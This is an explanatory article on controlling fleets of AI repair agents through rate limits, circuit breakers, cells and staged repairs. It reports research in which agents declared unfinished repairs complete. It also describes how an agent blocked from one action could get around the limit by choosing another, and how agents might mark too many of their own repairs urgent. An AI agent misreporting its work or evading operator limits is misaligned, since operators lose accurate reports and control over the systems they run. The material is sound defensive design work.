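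Tane wants most investigations to end in a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. He suggests teams start by giving an agent read-only access and their noisiest alert, then spend two weeks counting how often engineers reach a conclusion the agent missed. He is building a company, Polylane, around this idea and predicts that most teams won't adopt it.

Hochstein expects some teams to put AI agents on call and thinks the agents will often succeed. But Hochstein predicts that in a complex incident they can't handle, the agents will keep trying repairs that make matters worse, rather than page a person as Tane assumes. Engineers would join only later, and would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still acting. Hochstein also doubts that better models will make this easier, because their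 behaviour may become more complex without becoming more like a person's.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether an agent can recognise a problem it can't handle. Fu and colleagues' results favour Hochstein on this point. In 595 trials on tasks with several faults, the agent carried out only part of the repair, and in 549 of those it declared the job complete. These trials didn't measure how often an agent would page a person if it could, but an agent that reports success on an unfinished repair is unlikely to ask for help with it.

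Repeated attempts, the behaviour that worries Hochstein, can also help agents succeed. In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents that had misdiagnosed a fault still fixed it 22–62% of the time, partly because they noticed that it persisted and tried something else. One agent averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. A failed attempt does little harm on a test system with one agent, but on a shared database it can add to the load that every other agent is reacting to.

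Tane's pull requests would prevent some of the damage, because a person would see each change before it took effect. However, they suit lasting fixes better than urgent steps such as restarts. Tane's diagram also shows automation making some repairs directly. In the slow database example, one engineer might receive forty pull requests within a few minutes, each reasonable by itself. Reviewing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem unless the engineer noticed that they all depended on the same database.

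More sensitive alerts would also make simultaneous responses more common. If each of the forty agents investigated every 3% rise in latency, a slowdown much smaller than the one caused by the nightly backup would trigger them all.

The backup was harmless and would have ended by itself, whereas Hochstein imagines a fault too complex for the agents. An engineer who joined the backup incident at 2:20 would find two working databases and forty agents still moving traffic between them, and would probably have to stop the agents before trying any other repair.

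## Rate limits, backoff and circuit breakers

Each of the forty agents in the slow database example chose a plausible repair, and the database failed because too many of them acted at once. Engineers have long had the same problem with retries, and the controls they usually use can also limit repairs. These controls spread requests over time, cap how many a client can send, or stop them completely for a while.

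### Exponential backoff and jitter

A client that uses exponential backoff waits longer after each failed attempt. If b is the first wait and M is the longest one allowed, the wait before retry n, counting from 0, is

min(M, b × 2^n).

With b at 1 second and M at 30, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, then 30 seconds every time.

Backoff lowers the average rate of retries, but it doesn't separate clients that fail together. Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java* describes 500 copies of a program that time out at the same moment. They all use the same formula and settings, so 500 requests arrive after one second, 500 more at three seconds and 500 more at seven. Baeldung, a site for programmers, shows the same effect in a log where four clients call a service in the same millisecond, then do so again four seconds later.

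Jitter breaks up the waves of retries. With full jitter, each client waits a random time between zero and the backoff value. If all 500 clients pick their waits from a four-second window, about 125 retry in each second.

In *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, Brooker (2015) simulated many clients trying to write to the same database row at once. When writes collided, one succeeded and the other clients had to retry. *The default jitter* reports that full jitter needed about a third as many requests as retrying without backoff, but took about 2.5 times as long to finish all the writes. Backoff without jitter took more requests and more time than backoff with jitter.

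Another version, equal jitter, keeps half of the wait fixed and randomises the rest. In the simulation, it made slightly more requests than full jitter and took much longer. Redisson's software uses equal jitter by default. Redisson defends it because it guarantees a minimum wait, which helps when a single server needs a moment to recover.

Most of Amazon's client software now supports backoff with jitter. But Redisson found that all copies of Lettuce, a Java library for connecting to Redis databases, still reconnect on the same schedule unless engineers change the setting.

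Scheduled work can also synchronize. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) describes simulations by Floyd and Jacobson in which network devices that started out of sync came to send their messages at the same time. Adding randomness prevented this. According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon adds jitter to timers and periodic jobs, but gives each machine a constant delay instead of a new random one each time. Any overload the jobs cause then follows the same pattern every time, which makes the cause easier to find.

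#### When waiting doesn't reduce the load

Backoff postpones requests, but it reduces them only when clients wait for one request to finish before sending the next. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, contrasts a small group of workers that each do one job at a time with a website's million independent customers. A worker that has to wait sends fewer requests, but new customers keep arriving at the same rate because they don't know that others are waiting. When an AI agent sends out many helpers in parallel, they are more like the website's customers, because no helper waits for another to finish.

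A four-second freeze jammed the server that could complete 1,000 requests a second and received 400, because its clients retried immediately. If they had paused for two seconds before each retry, 1,600 requests would have been waiting at the end of the freeze instead of 2,400. New requests would have taken 1.6 seconds, within the clients' two-second limit, and the queue would have emptied about five seconds after the freeze ended. But after a ten-second freeze, the queue would hold 7,200 requests even with the pause. Every new attempt would time out, and the clients would soon send 1,600 attempts a second, as they did without backoff.

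The longest wait, M, should also be long enough that the system can handle all its clients retrying at that interval, according to the Cooperative Computing Lab's *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems*. With 100,000 clients and a server that completes 1,000 requests a second, M would have to be at least 100 seconds. Amazon usually limits the number of retries instead.

### Retry budgets and client-side throttling

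*Handling Overload* describes two limits that Google sets on retries. A client attempts a request at most three times, and it retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. In a widespread failure, the first limit alone would let traffic grow to almost three times normal, but with both limits it grows to only about 1.1 times normal.

A 10% retry budget reduces r to about 0.1 in the condition for lasting overload, λ(1 + r) > μ. The server with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second would then be stable up to about 909, compared with 250 when each client could retry three times. Its normal load of 400 would be well below that limit, so a freeze of any length would not cause lasting overload.

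Retries can still multiply between layers even if each layer has a retry budget. To prevent this, Google allows retries only in the layer directly above the one that rejected the request. If those retries fail, the retrying layer returns an "overloaded; don't retry" error to the layer above it.

Even rejecting requests takes work, and a server can become overloaded mostly by turning clients away. Google therefore has clients hold back some requests themselves. Over the last two minutes, each client counts the requests its application tried to make and the number that the server accepted. It then drops a new request, without sending it, with probability

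max(0, (requests − K × accepts)/(requests + 1)).

K, the multiplier on accepted requests, is usually 2. Suppose an application tried to make 1,000 requests and the server accepted 400. The client then drops each new request with probability (1,000 − 2 × 400)/1,001, or about 20%. Out of 1,000 requests it sends about 800, and the server rejects 400 of them. With K at 1.1, the client drops about 56% and sends about 440, so the server rejects only 40. Google generally prefers 2 because the extra requests let clients find out sooner that the server has recovered. If K were 2 and the server had accepted 600 of the 1,000, the drop probability would be zero and the client would send everything.

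Envoy's *Admission Control* documents a feature of Envoy, a program that passes traffic between services. The feature starts dropping requests when the success rate falls below a threshold that operators choose.

The method needs no communication between clients, but each client has to send enough requests to judge the server's condition. Google warns that it may not work well for clients that send requests only occasionally. For example, a repair agent that acts twice a night would learn almost nothing about the server from its own requests.

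### Token buckets and queues

A token bucket limits a client's rate while allowing short bursts. The bucket holds up to B tokens and gains R tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses one token, so a client can make at most B + Rt requests in t seconds.

The AWS SDK has used a token bucket for retries since 2016. Clients can retry freely while tokens remain and only at a fixed rate after that. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) describes a variant in which each successful request adds a tenth of a token. A client whose requests mostly succeed can retry every failure, but it soon runs out of tokens in a major outage.

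Token buckets don't prevent a fleet from using its saved tokens all at once. If 1,000 clients have ten tokens each, they can send 10,000 retries in the same second without any of them exceeding its limit.

Other throttles hold excess requests in a queue and release them at a fixed rate. This protects the server without discarding work, but clients may have given up on some requests by the time the queue releases them. The release rate also has to be below the server's current capacity, which is hard to know. Google found that requests per second is often a poor measure of load, because some requests take far more work than others and a new software version can change the mix. It prefers to measure processor use directly.

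#### GitHub, 26 August 2026

GitHub's outage on 26 August 2026 shows that a throttle can have little room for error. During a daily peak, a burst of events saturated a database that supports GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs. Jobs failed to start or waited in queues. Engineers switched to another copy of the database, which helped only partly.

GitHub already had throttles on incoming work but had set them about 10% too high, according to the status report quoted in *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* (Hochstein, 2026). Suppose a database can complete 1,000 writes a second and a throttle lets in 1,100. The backlog grows by 6,000 writes a minute while demand stays high. If the throttle lets in 900, the backlog shrinks by 6,000 a minute. GitHub hasn't published its database's capacity, but near that capacity a small error in the limit can determine whether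 the system recovers.

Tighter throttling and restarts brought the core service back by 15:45 UTC. Engineers then raised the limits gradually between 15:54 and 17:22 because they now knew that the original setting was wrong. The event queue was empty at 17:40. GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker to reduce incoming work when the database first showed signs of stress, but it plans to add one.

Throttling makes service worse for some users while the system recovers. Hochstein points out that blocking less important requests first can reduce the harm, but engineers have to build that ability before an outage. Google labels every request with one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server rejects the least important first.

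The throttle's location also matters. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns that a single throttle may protect one component but shift the overload to another.

### Limits on how fast automation can act

A velocity limit applies the same idea to repairs. For example, a company might let its automation remove at most 5% of a service's capacity in any ten minutes. Before each removal, the software adds up what it has removed in the last ten minutes and blocks the new removal if it would bring the total above 5%.

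Suppose a service has 200 servers and needs 150 of them. A faulty health checker reports that 100 are broken. Without a rate limit, the automation removes all 100 and the service fails. If a limit lets it remove only ten immediately and ten more every ten minutes, the service has enough servers for 50 minutes, which gives an engineer time to discover that the checker is wrong.

If nobody responds, the limit only delays the outage. The company therefore also needs a minimum, such as never going below 160 servers.

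The way the software counts removals can weaken the limit. If a limit of ten removals per ten minutes resets at fixed times, such as 2:00 and 2:10, the automation can remove ten servers at 2:09 and ten more at 2:10. If servers that return to service no longer count toward the limit, a health check that alternates between passing and failing can cause the automation to keep removing servers and putting them back.

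Separate limits, like those Amazon promised for its load balancers, can add up to a large total. If twenty programs manage the same 200 servers and each can remove 5% of them, together they can remove all 200 at once.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a class of requests once too many of them fail. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states. In the closed state, requests go through, just as current flows through a closed electrical circuit.

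| State | What happens to requests | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All go through, and the breaker counts recent failures | Failures pass a threshold within a set period, and the breaker opens |
| Open | All fail immediately | A timer runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few go through as a test | Several successes in a row close it, and any failure opens it again |

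A circuit breaker might open when more than 10% of requests fail, an example threshold from the IEEE Computer Society. It might then wait 30 seconds before letting five test requests through. The pause gives a failing server time to recover and keeps the calling program from tying up memory and connections while it waits for answers.

A breaker can also turn a partial failure into a complete one. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, imagines a database that splits its records alphabetically across three machines. If the machine that holds A to H becomes overloaded, requests for the other letters still work, but a breaker that treats the database as one service has to block all requests or none. Separate breakers for the three machines would solve this, but Brooker notes that clients usually don't know how a service divides its data, and mostly shouldn't.

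The Amazon Builders' Library says that a circuit breaker makes a system hard to test, because it gives the system two very different modes, and that it can greatly lengthen recovery. While the breaker is open, a server that could still answer half of its requests gets none of them. Amazon prefers to limit retries with token buckets.

#### Breakers that open and close together

Circuit breakers in many programs can synchronise if they all monitor the same service. Suppose 100 programs each send 100 requests a second to a database that can normally handle 12,000. The database freezes for a few seconds, and all 100 breakers open at about the same time. Thirty seconds later they become half-open, and each lets through five test requests.

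The database has restarted with an empty cache, so it can handle only 6,000 requests a second for now. The 500 test requests all succeed, so every breaker closes and the full 10,000 requests a second return. This overloads the database, the breakers open again, and the database sits idle for the next 30 seconds, although it could be answering 6,000 requests a second. The cycle repeats until these short bursts have refilled the cache.

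The test requests did not reveal the problem because they created a much smaller load. Random timers would help. If the 100 programs returned evenly over a minute, the load would rise by about 170 requests a second every second. It would take 36 seconds to reach 6,000 requests a second, in which time the cache could refill. Each breaker could also restore its own traffic gradually, as GitHub's engineers did by hand.

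Microsoft suggests that an overloaded service can tell callers how long to wait before retrying. But if it gives them all the same delay, they will retry at the same time.

#### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

US stock markets replaced the trading pauses they introduced after the 2010 flash crash with a system called limit up-limit down. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* says the system prevents trades in a share after a large, sudden move in its price. On the morning of 24 August 2015, shares fell sharply amid fears about China's economy, and the system halted trading 1,278 times, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. By one estimate in Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*, about 85% of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one.

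A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than those shares and sell it when it is more expensive. That morning, they often couldn't tell what the shares were worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the shares held by funds did not start trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) when the market opened, because of safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off. Fund prices fell rapidly, which triggered trading halts in the funds too. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

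The halts also made it harder for prices to recover. Orders to buy and sell built up while trading was paused, and limits on the price at which a fund could reopen slowed its rebound.

Breakers on different funds tended to open together. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that funds whose prices followed the S&P 500 more closely were more likely to have a trading pause. Each breaker responded only to its own fund's price, but the prices were moving for the same reasons.

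The late openings probably also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from tripping. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces a summary by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says the index fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The index was out of date because it used Friday's closing prices for NYSE shares that hadn't opened yet.

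The safeguards were only part of the cause. Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30, yet a fund that tracks the 100 largest companies there was also extremely volatile. Gerig and Murphy attribute the funds' pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of standing orders to buy and sell, either of which can move prices without a halt. In the opening minutes, exchange-traded products had over 90% fewer of these orders near the current price than normal.

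Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) describes the halts as a protection against wider contagion, but says that differences in when and how exchanges responded made the problems worse. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* proposed wider price limits for reopening and automatic extensions of a halt when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. A pause is more useful if traders can still find out what something is worth. The five-second pause that seemed to help in 2010 covered only a single contract, and the shares behind it kept trading.

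### Limits for a fleet of AI agents

A rate limit on each AI agent would not have prevented the outage in the slow database example. No agent acted more than three times, and each waited at least four minutes between actions. A rule that allowed each agent one action every four minutes would have permitted every step.

Separate limits for each customer are often set on the assumption that customers are unlikely to reach them at the same time. In one of Google's examples, a service with 10,000 processors gives its four largest customers quotas that total 13,000. That is reasonable if the customers act independently, but agents that read the same alert may all use their full quotas at once.

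Local limits also become less accurate as a fleet grows. Brooker's 2022 simulation of retries divided the same total traffic among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients, so each client in a larger group saw fewer requests. With more clients, circuit breakers stopped retries too early and token buckets stopped them too late. Brooker notes that sharing information between clients would change the results but make the system considerably more complex.

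#### A shared budget for repairs

A company can instead set one restart limit for the whole fleet. In the slow database example, the forty services normally send the database a total of 6,000 queries a second. A restarted service sends an extra 450 a second for about a minute, until its cache refills. The backup reduces the database's capacity to 7,000 queries a second, so two services can restart at once, bringing the total to 6,900, but three would overload it.

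Suppose an agent needs one of two permits to restart a service and keeps the permit until the cache has refilled. Starting at 2:05, ten services could restart by 2:10 without overloading the database. The backup would then end and response times would return to normal. If the other ten agents checked again before using their permits, they would find nothing to repair.

That second check is essential if repairs wait in a queue, because a restart that made sense at 2:05 may be harmful at 2:15. In Amazon's DNS system, the old plan was similarly harmful by the time an Enactor applied it.

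A lock is a single permit, so only one agent can act at a time. This is simpler and safer than a budget, but forty one-minute repairs would take forty minutes. A lock also needs an expiry time in case the agent holding it crashes. If the agent is only slow, the lock may expire before the work is done, and a second agent can then start.

#### Counting effects instead of actions

A budget that counted only restarts would not cover the twenty agents that doubled their servers at 2:08. Each doubling added 225 queries a second, and together they would have raised demand from 6,000 to 10,500, more than the database could handle even after the backup ended.

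The budget could instead limit extra database queries to 900 a second. A restart would use 450 and a doubling 225, so the agents could do two restarts, four doublings, or one restart and two doublings at the same time. Any of these would keep demand at 6,900.

Counting effects also matters because an AI agent can look for a way around a refusal. An agent that can't restart a service might redeploy it, or remove all its servers and add them back. Either would empty the caches as a restart does. Microsoft recommends that ordinary programs respond similarly to an open circuit breaker, for instance by trying another operation that does the same job. But an engineer chooses that alternative in advance, whereas an AI agent can come up with its own. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested often recovered from a wrong diagnosis by trying something else, which is useful but could also let them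 get around a limit on one kind of action.

A budget based on each action's effect is difficult to apply because someone has to estimate that effect. An operator could count an unfamiliar action as using the whole budget, so that it runs alone, and reduce that amount after measuring what the action does. The software around the agent should track how much of the budget is used, because an agent that has misunderstood the fault will probably misjudge the effect of its repair too.

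#### Shared limits at the model provider

Agents may also share a limit that their operator doesn't control, such as the number of requests an AI provider accepts from one company. *The thundering herd behind your 429s* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that such a limit refuses many requests at the same instant, which synchronises the retries more tightly than an ordinary slowdown would. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) found that standard exponential backoff causes excessive retries when independent clients share a quota, because no client can see how much the others are using. It proposes that clients adapt their retry timing.

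For forty agents in one company, a shared queue for model calls would be simpler, and it could also prioritize the agent working on the most serious fault.

#### When the budget is unavailable

Every agent depends on a shared budget. If it fails, the agents can either act without permission, which removes the limit, or wait, which stops all automated repair. The operator has to choose between these before an outage, and also has to keep the budget's records away from the systems that the agents repair. If the records were in the slow database, agents would have trouble getting permission to fix it.

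Google's quota system reduces this problem somewhat. It collects usage figures from all its servers in real time and sends each server a limit to enforce. If the central system failed, the servers could presumably keep using their last limits for a while, although those would gradually become outdated.

Fixed time slots are another possible fallback. A company could use constant delays, like those Amazon gives its machines, to assign two of its forty agents to each minute of a 20-minute cycle. The agents would only need accurate clocks and a rule that no repair runs past its slot. However, an agent with an urgent repair might have to wait almost 20 minutes.

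### The cost of slowing a correct repair

Rate limits also delay correct repairs. During GitHub's outage of 6 August 2026, internal rate limits slowed the recovery after the core services were working again, and engineers had to raise the limits to clear the backlog.

A delay can do little harm compared with the outage it prevents. Suppose 20 of the 200 servers really are broken and return errors. With the 5% velocity limit, the automation removes ten immediately and the other ten after ten minutes. During those ten minutes, about 5.3% of requests fail, which is as many failures as a complete outage of 32 seconds would cause. If a false alarm without the limit would cause an hour's outage, the limit is worthwhile as long as at least one such false alarm occurs for every 114 real faults of this size.

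Delaying a repair does more harm if the fault gets worse in the meantime. A server that writes corrupt records may do damage in ten minutes that takes days to undo. An operator could reserve part of the fleet's budget for such cases, but agents might then describe too many of their own repairs as urgent. Google avoids a similar problem by setting each request's level of importance near the point where the request enters the system and passing that level on automatically. An operator could likewise set the priority in the alert, before any agent reads it.

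Engineers still need a way to override the limits, and Microsoft recommends a manual control for circuit breakers. But removing a limit would release all the waiting repairs at once. On 26 August, GitHub's engineers raised their throttles in steps and checked the system's readings after each step, so they could stop before the database became overloaded again.

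## Limiting how far one action can reach

A rate limit slows a harmful repair, but the repair can still eventually reach every customer. In the slow database example, forty services share one database, so a single bad command there could cause a company-wide outage. The blast radius of a fault or action is the part of the system it can affect. Engineers reduce it by dividing the system into parts that can fail separately.

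### Cells

A cell is a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and database, that handles a fixed share of the customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. A thin layer called the cell router sends each request to the right cell, often by customer number. A company with 30 servers can divide the same 30 among its cells, but it also needs the router and tools for managing many copies.

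With n equal cells, a fault in one cell affects 1/n of customers, which is 10% with ten cells and 1% with a hundred. This doesn't by itself reduce the average harm, because ten cells have ten times as many chances to fail as one. AWS argues that cells fail less often and recover faster than one large system, because engineers can test a small cell at its maximum load.

Confining a failure to a few customers can be worse for customers than spreading it across all of them. If 5% of all requests fail at random, one retry cuts the failure rate to 0.25%. But if one cell in twenty is down, the 5% of customers in that cell have no service however often they retry.

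Suppose the company with the slow database splits its system into ten cells, each with its own copy of the forty services and a smaller database. A backup that slows one cell's database could set off the same restarts there, but 90% of customers wouldn't notice. If all ten backups start at 2:00, however, the agents in all ten cells get the same alert, so the company also has to run the backups at different times.

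An agent can also break the isolation between cells by moving customers out of a failed cell. AWS did not design cells to take over each other's customers. Suppose ten cells each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other nine can absorb its load by running at 89%, but if three fail, the remaining seven would have to run at 114%. And if one customer's requests caused the failure, moving that customer also moves the fault to the new cell.

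### Shuffle sharding

If eight servers are split into four separate pairs and one customer's requests crash both servers in a pair, a quarter of customers lose service. Shuffle sharding gives each customer two servers chosen from the eight, so customers' pairs can overlap. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains that there are 28 possible pairs (8 × 7 / 2), so only about one customer in 28 loses both servers. Of the other 27 pairs, 12 include one of the crashed servers and 15 include neither.

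Customers who lose one server keep their service only if their programs try the other, as AWS's earlier post *Shuffle Sharding* points out. (That post gives 56 pairs because it counts each pair in both orders.) The service still loses a quarter of its servers. If customers use all 28 pairs equally, the load on each of the other six servers rises by about 29%, so each needs enough spare capacity to handle the increase.

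The odds improve quickly with more servers. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five servers from 100. If one customer has five servers, the number of ways a second customer's five can include exactly k of them is

C(5, k) × C(95, 5 − k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chances in the table match those in *AWS Shuffle Sharding* (2019), a blog post about an Amazon talk.

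| Servers shared | Combinations | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57,940,519 | 77% |
| 1 | 15,917,725 | 21% |
| 2 | 1,384,150 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 44,650 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 475 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.0000013% |

Two particular customers have a 1 in 75 million chance of sharing all five servers. But a million customers form so many pairs that about 6,600 of them would share all five. Amazon's DNS service, Route 53, avoids this by checking new assignments against existing ones. It gives each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, and makes sure that no two domains share more than two.

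Shuffle sharding works best when a single customer causes the fault. Suppose each of 28 customers is assigned a different pair of the eight servers, and ten of the customers send harmful requests at once. Each server then has a 97% chance of serving at least one of those ten. Dividing the servers into four separate pairs, with seven customers on each pair, would not lower that chance.

Shuffle sharding usually costs nothing extra, according to AWS, but it can spread work less evenly. *Shuffle Sharding*, from the monitoring database project Cortex, explains that spreading every customer across all servers balances the load well but lets one customer's fault affect everyone. Airbnb started with shuffle sharding for a gateway that served more than 500 internal tenants. Zhang and Sahin, in *Sharding a GraphQL Gateway for Blast Radius Reduction*, say the company later added targeted divisions,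 partly so that engineers could quickly quarantine a troublesome operation.

### Static stability

A statically stable service keeps working when something it depends on fails, because it already has what it needs. Suppose a service receives 600 requests a second and each server can handle 100. It needs six servers, but its operator runs nine, three in each of three zones. If a zone fails, the six remaining servers can carry the full load.

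A service running in z zones needs spare capacity equal to 1/(z − 1) of normal demand to survive the loss of one zone. That is 100% with two zones, 50% with three and 20% with six. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* says that Amazon uses the 50% figure for services in three zones, and that the loss of a zone then "requires no action".

Instead of keeping spare servers running, a service can launch new ones when a zone fails. This is cheaper, but AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* warns that it depends on the surviving zones having enough room and on the systems that launch servers. A zone failure would probably lead many customers to request new servers at the same time. In the October 2025 outage, virtual machines that were already running kept working, but requests for new ones failed. A service with enough spare servers running would not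 have needed new ones.

Static stability therefore removes one response instead of controlling it. AWS's *Static stability* argues that the most reliable recovery is the one requiring the fewest changes. But the load balancer still relies on health checks to stop sending requests to the failed zone, and a false alarm in two zones at once would leave three servers to handle a load that needs six.

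Some faults are too subtle for health checks to catch. If one of three zones has such a fault and a request passes through five services, each picking a zone at random, the request has only a 13% chance of avoiding the faulty zone ((2/3)^5 ≈ 0.13). If the request stays in one zone, the chance is 67%. AWS uses this arithmetic to explain why it keeps some of its basic services within single zones.

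Cost-cutting agents might remove the three extra servers, so the operator should set the minimum number of servers in software that those agents can't change.

### Acting in one cell at a time

Cells limit the damage only if people and programs don't change them all at once. Brooker (2022), in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, calls software releases one of the dominant causes of correlated failure, because a release can reach every redundant copy. Brooker counts configuration changes and operators' actions as releases too, so the same reasoning covers automated repairs. Google's June 2025 fault spread because its systems copied policy changes worldwide within seconds, which releasing changes in stages is meant to prevent.

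Amazon's own releases are slow by comparison. An article by the engineer Clare Liguori, which AWS (2021) submitted to the US standards agency NIST, describes a typical one:

- The new code goes to a single machine or a similarly small unit, which serves at most 10% of requests in its region or zone, for at least an hour.
- It then goes to the rest of a quiet region, one zone or cell at a time, followed by a wait of at least 12 hours.
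- A busy region comes next, then groups of regions, with at least two to four hours after each group.

A full release takes four or five business days. If an alarm fires at any stage, the software automatically restores the previous version.

A repair can't follow this process exactly. Amazon's pipeline holds back new releases while an alarm is active, unless a developer overrides it, but a repair normally starts when an alarm is already active. That alarm can't show whether the repair made things worse, so the agent has to compare the repaired cell with cells it hasn't touched.

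Suppose a service has 20 equal cells, all slow, and an agent proposes to restart them. A restart takes one minute, the caches take another minute to refill, and the monitoring system averages its readings over two minutes. A restart's full effect therefore takes about four minutes to appear in the readings, and the agent has to wait longer than that before restarting more cells.

| Minutes since start | Cells restarted | Total so far | Wait afterwards |
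|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (5%) | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 3 | 4 (20%) | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 6 | 10 (50%) | 6 minutes |
| 22 | 10 | 20 (100%) | 6 minutes |

The repair takes 28 minutes, including the last check. If response time in the first cell falls from three seconds to one while the other 19 cells stay at three, the restart probably helped. If all 20 have fallen to one second, the fault has ended by itself and the agent should stop. In the slow database example, this comparison would have kept the agents from attributing the backup's effects to the database or to their own actions.

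The wait also has to include enough requests. Liguori gives the example of requiring at least 100 requests of a particular kind before a release can continue. If a repair breaks 1% of requests, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 requests will fail. It takes about 460 requests to reduce that chance to 1%.

#### The cost of waiting

In this example, the average cell waits about 17 minutes longer than if the agent restarted everything at once. If the fault makes 5% of requests fail, the delay causes as many failed requests as a complete 52-second outage. Suppose a harmful repair would take down each cell it touches for 30 minutes. Stopping after the first cell limits the damage to the equivalent of a 90-second outage of the whole service. Staging is then worthwhile if the agent proposes at least one harmful repair for every 33 good ones.

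If the fault makes every request fail, the delay is equivalent to a 17-minute outage, and a wrong repair can't make service much worse. Acting everywhere at once may then be better, provided the action can't damage data.

A fault can also spread faster than the agent repairs it. Suppose attackers control one cell and double their reach every five minutes. They would control all 20 in about 22 minutes, just as the agent in the table started on its last ten cells. With steps of 1, 3 and 16 cells and five-minute waits, the agent would start the last step after ten minutes, when the attackers had four cells. For urgent fixes, Amazon similarly shortens the waits but keeps the steps, and its most senior engineers scrutinise the change.

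### What an AI agent can touch

An operator can give the agent in each cell credentials that work only there, so that a misdiagnosis by one agent affects only one cell. But if 20 agents read the same alert, they can still restart all 20 of their cells at once without any agent exceeding its permissions. AWS's rule for its own releases is to avoid updating several zones of a region at the same time. A fleet of agents needs a similar rule for its combined actions, such as a fixed order in which agents may act on their cells.

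The limits should also be enforced outside the agent. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a design in which a read-only agent diagnoses the fault and a second agent proposes a repair using only seven kinds of action. Ordinary software checks the proposal's scope and looks for conflicts before anything runs. If it rejects the proposal, it gives the reason, and the second agent gets up to three attempts. The design doesn't depend on trusting the agent, but the agent could still choose a permitted action that is wrong for the fault.

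A small pilot supports putting the limits in the system itself. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) gave an agent several kinds of interface for configuring a network that many customers shared. Better interfaces made the agent more reliable, but they didn't change how often it damaged other customers' connections. The network already kept those customers apart, and the agent tended to abandon tasks it couldn't complete. The pilot used one model and at most 20 runs per interface for each task, so it could easily have missed a rare failure.

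Narrow permissions also make an agent easier to evaluate. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) finds its strongest evidence in Narya, an earlier system that predicts failures and takes a limited set of preventive steps. Narya had 15 months of results from live use, and the survey attributes the strength of that evidence to Narya's narrow range of actions and conditions.

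### Undoing a failed repair

Reversible actions let an agent recover from a wrong diagnosis. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of AI agents around a rule they call transactional no-regression. It measures how bad a fault is with the formula

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the operator chooses the weights. A complete outage counts as infinitely severe.

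Before a repair, the mitigation agent records the system's state and severity. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is the same or lower, the agent keeps the changes. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses them and the mitigation agent can try another plan. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair and then falls to 9, so the agent keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

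Chen and colleagues prove that a completed or reversed repair never leaves severity above its starting level, assuming that only one agent can make changes at a time, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and each repair has a limited number of commands. The guarantee doesn't cover severity during the repair. Customers would experience the rise from 12 to 18 even though the rule treats it as an internal step.

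#### Benchmark results

With the 2024 model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. It solved half of the 18 problems in ITBench, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. However, STRATUS took about 14 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, while the next best agent took less than four.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of STRATUS to see which mattered. It solved two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems with a single attempt, three when it could retry without undoing its failed attempts, and nine when it could also undo them. This is good evidence that failed repairs get in the way of later ones, although the sample is small.

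The ITBench result is less convincing. In eight of those problems, STRATUS restarted components one by one, which worked because the artificial fault didn't return after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults. Fu and colleagues note that ITBench counts a fault as repaired when its alert clears, and that AIOpsLab requires only that every service is up afterwards. STRATUS checks alerts and component health to decide when to stop, so it can keep trying until it passes much the same test as the benchmarks use.

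#### Where undo fails

Some actions can't be fully undone. STRATUS blocks destructive commands or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. But Brooker points out that rolling back software doesn't restore lost or corrupted data, whether in databases, caches or queued requests. In the slow database example, the agents could not have undone their restarts, because the restarts had emptied the caches.

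The no-regression rule also sets no waiting time before the second measurement. If an agent measures severity after one minute but the harm takes four minutes to appear, the agent will keep a bad repair.

The rule also doesn't yet work when several agents make changes at once, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 40 copies of STRATUS each manage one service on the same database. One copy might make a good repair, detect a rise in severity caused by the other 39, and undo the repair. All 40 might also undo their changes at the same moment, which would be another correlated response.

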